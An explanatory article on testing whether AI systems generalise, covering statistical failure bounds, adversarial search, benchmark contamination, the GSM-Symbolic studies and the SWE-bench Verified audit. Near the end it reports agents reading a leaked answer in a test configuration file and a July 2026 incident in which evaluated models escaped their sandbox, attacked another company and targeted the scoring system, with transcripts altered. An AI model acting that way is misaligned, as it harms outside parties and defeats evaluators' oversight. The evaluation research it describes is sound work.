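For large k, the bound is close to 3/k. A single failure raises it, for example from 14 to 22 per cent with 20 values. In a leave-one-out test over seven attack families, like the one King and colleagues ran, the bound would be 35 per cent even if the detector passed on every family. The bound is also valid only if the seven families are a random sample of all the families the detector will meet, which is hard to defend when researchers chose them from known attacks.

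The number of trials at each value still matters up to a point. If the robot falls in 20 per cent of trials at some value, it will complete five trials without a fall 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). If testers miss a third of the failing values in this way, the bound for 59 values rises from 5 to about 7.4 per cent. With 20 trials at each value, they would miss only about 1 per cent of such values, so further trials are more useful at new values.

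### When an opponent chooses the value

The bound applies to values drawn at random from those the system meets in use. An attacker picks the variant that works, whereas nobody sets a floor's friction to make a robot fall. If a filter fails on 5 per cent of 1,000 possible disguises, the attacker has 50 that work and needs only one.

An attacker who doesn't know the weak points can search for them. If each random attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^m. At a failure rate of 5 per cent, an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure in 59 attempts, the same number of draws that lets a tester claim a rate of at most 5 per cent. After the first success, the attacker can repeat it indefinitely.

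Testers can also search for weak points. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) used templates that turn one mathematical problem into many by changing names and numbers. In one template, a cook peels a certain number of shrimps a minute and fries a certain number at a time, and the question is how long a larger batch takes. The method is called logic-preserving difficulty scaling because every variant needs the same steps.

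Mondorf and colleagues estimated how hard a variant is for a given model by measuring how far the model's response is from its correct responses to other variants of the same template. A response far from all of these is more likely to be wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of templates, a random wrong answer was farther away than a random right one 80 per cent of the time when the distance was computed from the network's internal values, and 78 per cent when it was computed from the text alone. They then searched for harder variants by changing one name or number at a time and keeping the changes that raised the distance.

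Accuracy fell by up to five times as much on the variants found this way as on random ones, a direct measure of how much a random sample can understate the loss an opponent would find. An opponent without access to the network's internal values could use the text version, which works almost as well. The experiment used models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 families, which are no longer among the strongest, and the ratio may differ for newer models.

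The worst result a search finds is a lower limit on how bad the worst case is, since a better search may find something worse. Testers should therefore report how many attempts they made and what access they had to the model, and keep this result separate from the average over random values.

### Whether a language model has already seen the test

A physicist who leaves all simulations at 1000 GeV out of training knows that the network has not seen that mass. A large language model's training data may include much of the public web, and outsiders usually can't inspect it, so a claim that a task variant was held out needs separate evidence.

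Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways in which information about the answers can reach a model.

| Route | What reaches the model | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test questions or their answers, even if reworded | Keep the questions private |
| Derivative | The documents from which someone wrote the questions | Check sources, and write questions that combine several |
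| Temporal | The outcome that a question asks the model to predict | Ask about outcomes still unknown when training ended |
| Distributional | Many other problems with the same pattern | Alter the problems and compare scores |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test itself | Isolate the model and review what it did |

A private test set blocks only the direct route by which test content can reach a model. For example, medical questions written from published case reports may be private, but a model trained on the reports can still reproduce the diagnosis. Angulo and colleagues propose that every published score come with a statement about each of five routes, where "unknown" is an acceptable answer. None of the 41 documents they reviewed addressed all five. Their two coders often disagreed about when a category applied, so the review's more detailed statistics are less reliable.

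Dates are also weaker evidence that a test is unseen than they seem. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) discusses Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which has a stated knowledge cutoff of January 2025 but was released in February 2026. The physics olympiad took place between those dates, in July 2025. The paper argues that developers may add material from after the cutoff in the final stages of training, so an exam is safe from contamination only if it appears after the model's release.

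### Problems with new numbers and new stories

One response is to generate a new version of each problem for every test. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues published GSM-Symbolic, an early benchmark of this kind. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school-level word problems, and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that language models lacked genuine reasoning.

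In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test on 20 of the models, all with fewer than 30 billion weights. The 5,000 new questions come from only 100 templates, and a model that struggles with one version of a problem tends to struggle with the others. After allowing for this, they found a statistically significant change in only eight models. The other 12 may also have been affected, since 100 original problems are too few to detect a small drop reliably.

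The new versions also contained larger numbers, so the test changed two parameters at once, familiarity and difficulty. Once Długosz and colleagues controlled for number size, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) makes the more general point that new numbers alter the mathematics as well as the wording. A model that handles 6 × 4 but fails on 87 × 46 may simply be bad at multiplication.

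In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) separated some of these effects with newer models. They rewrote the story around each problem, for example by turning a spreading plague into a spreading rumour, but kept the calculation and the answer. They did this for both the original GSM8K problems and the GSM-Symbolic versions with new numbers. The table shows the change in accuracy from the original problems, in percentage points.

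| Model | New story | New names and numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | −2.6 | −1.3 | −7.6 |
| GPT-5.1, minimal reasoning | −4.7 | −2.2 | −11.3 |
| o3 | −3.4 | −2.2 | −8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −3.5 | −0.9 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | −6.8 | −3.4 | −9.7 |

Changing only the numbers reduced these models' performance slightly. For the first four, making both changes reduced performance by more than the sum of the two separate drops, so testing each change on its own would have missed part of the problem.

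Some of the loss comes from how Singh and colleagues selected the rewritten problems. To avoid easy ones, they removed many on which three other models agreed, but they did not filter the original problems this way. Suppose the three models all solve 80 of 100 new problems and disagree on the other 20. The tested model gets 98 per cent of the first group right and 70 per cent of the second, or 92.4 per cent overall. If the filter removes half of the first group, the model's score falls to 88.7 per cent, although no problem has become harder. In the study, the average relative drop reached about 28 per cent with the strictest filter. The results in the table use a medium filter and probably overstate the loss on a typical rewritten problem.

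Other tests suggest that familiar content helps models. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced real people and places in documents with fictitious ones, then asked nine models questions that the documents answer. All nine did significantly worse when the replacement changed the correct answer, but only three did when the answer stayed the same. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to guess missing parts of test questions. The models guessed correctly much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks.

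Current models do very well on some new problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 reached 97 per cent on two mathematics competitions that ask for a final answer, and that GPT-5.4 scored 95 per cent on the 2026 US olympiad, which asks for proofs. A new competition problem can still follow a familiar pattern, so these results are stronger evidence about performance on new examples than on new kinds of task.

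Templates can also be used to test whether a model's accuracy on a held-out value is predictable. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, translated 100 templates into 15 languages and made 20 questions from each translation, 30,000 in all. Language is a category, but it has measurable properties, such as how much web text exists in it and how far its grammar differs from English. A statistical formula that used these properties and those of the model, such as its size, predicted a model's accuracy in a language left out of the fit to within 6.0 points. Adding results on 10 templates in the new language reduced the error to 4.19 points.

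The formula explained 92 per cent of the variation between languages but only 23 per cent of the variation specific to one model in one language. It can therefore predict that Marathi will be harder than Danish for most models, but it is poor at identifying a model that is unusually weak in Danish. The formula was tested on languages that were not used to fit it, but the models had probably trained on text in all of them.

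### An audit of a coding benchmark

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from public Python projects. A model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on 23 February 2026, explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

OpenAI's engineers first examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some tests require a particular function name that isn't in the bug report, and others check for features that weren't requested in it. A model that solved everything except those 82 problems would score 83.6 per cent, which left little room for honest improvement on the best published score at the time, 80.9 per cent.

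OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems (6.2 per cent of the benchmark) that the audit had judged almost impossible. Some of the solutions may have been lucky guesses, but in one case the model's written reasoning referred to a parameter that the hidden tests required and the bug report omitted, and linked that parameter to a later release of the software.

To look for exposure more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns about each problem. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text. GPT-5 had access to the correct fix, so its questions could have included hints, and OpenAI used another model to check the clearest cases for this. The audit establishes that all three models had seen some of the material, but not how many points each had gained from it.

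Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and found fewer and milder signs of exposure in it. But in a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code written by language models, cites another audit in which models found leaked solutions in SWE-bench Pro and scored substantially worse after the auditors removed them.

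Prior exposure to test cases doesn't always change the result. *EvoOtter* (2026) presents a system that writes tests to reproduce reported bugs. The system performed no worse on bugs dated after the release of its language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, than on earlier ones. The release date is a safer dividing line than a stated knowledge cutoff. But the later bugs could have been easier, and the paper draws no firm conclusion.

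### Private tests in safety evaluations

The effect of earlier exposure to test material depends on what a safety evaluation measures. If the evaluation tests whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, having seen the exercises before makes the model look more dangerous than it is. This error is on the cautious side, although broken tests can make the model look less dangerous than it is. If the evaluation tests whether a model refuses harmful requests or a detector catches attacks, training on the published examples makes the system look safer than it is, so new, unpublished variants matter most here.

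Developers and government bodies have moved towards private tests. In its February audit, OpenAI called on industry and academia to invest in original, privately written benchmarks, and in its later one it warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to release. At NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks, two of which it described as held-out and uncontaminated. One is a semi-private set of abstract puzzles, and the other is PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI built. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has also started a programme of independent evaluations on blind datasets.

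A private test protects against memorised answers, but it tests generalisation to a new parameter value only if the task parameter changes. The TrojAI evaluators kept their test data private, and Reese and colleagues report that a detection technique that works on one type of AI often fails on another. A private test on image networks alone would not have revealed this limit.

NIST points out that agents with tools can also find answers during a test, even when the benchmark is newer than the model. CAISI discovered that agents had read the solution to a hacking exercise in a configuration file where someone had left it by accident. Cutting off the internet would not have helped, because the answer was inside the test environment.

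Isolation may also fail. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models being evaluated for cyber capabilities escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI, which ran the evaluation, first said that the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that the attack was aimed at the scoring system. The investigators also found that the models' transcripts had been altered, so reviewing transcripts alone would not be a reliable way to check such a system.

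### Familiar cases and average performance

Someone who runs an ordinary service could reasonably object that average performance matters more than the worst result on an unusual input, because most of the service's inputs are familiar. Suppose 98 per cent of cases resemble the training data. Version A is right on 95 per cent of familiar cases and 70 per cent of unseen ones, while version B is right on 94.5 and 80 per cent. Version B generalises much better, but version A makes fewer mistakes overall, with an average accuracy of 94.5 per cent against 94.2.

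Older benchmarks may also be good enough for choosing between models, since a model with an inflated score can still be ranked correctly. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) describes research on image classifiers in which accuracy on two well-known test sets closely tracked accuracy on new ones built by the same procedure. However, the new sets contained new examples of familiar tasks rather than held-out parameter values.

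Whether the average is a good basis for choosing depends on how much harm mistakes do and how often unseen cases occur. In the example, version B becomes the better choice if a mistake on an unseen case does more than 2.45 times as much harm as one on a familiar case. If both do equal harm, B is better once unseen cases exceed about 4.8 per cent of the total. A company can't measure that share before deployment, which is one reason to keep monitoring a system in use. A March 2026 report by CAISI staff, listed by NIST, describes a growing need for such monitoring alongside tests before deployment.

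The share of unseen cases that a warehouse robot meets may change slowly enough for last month's records to be a fair guide, but attackers can change the share that a spam filter or an attack detector meets. An attacker who finds that version A is wrong on 30 per cent of unseen cases can send only unseen cases. Last month's records, in which 98 per cent of cases were familiar, then don't help predict the attacks to come.
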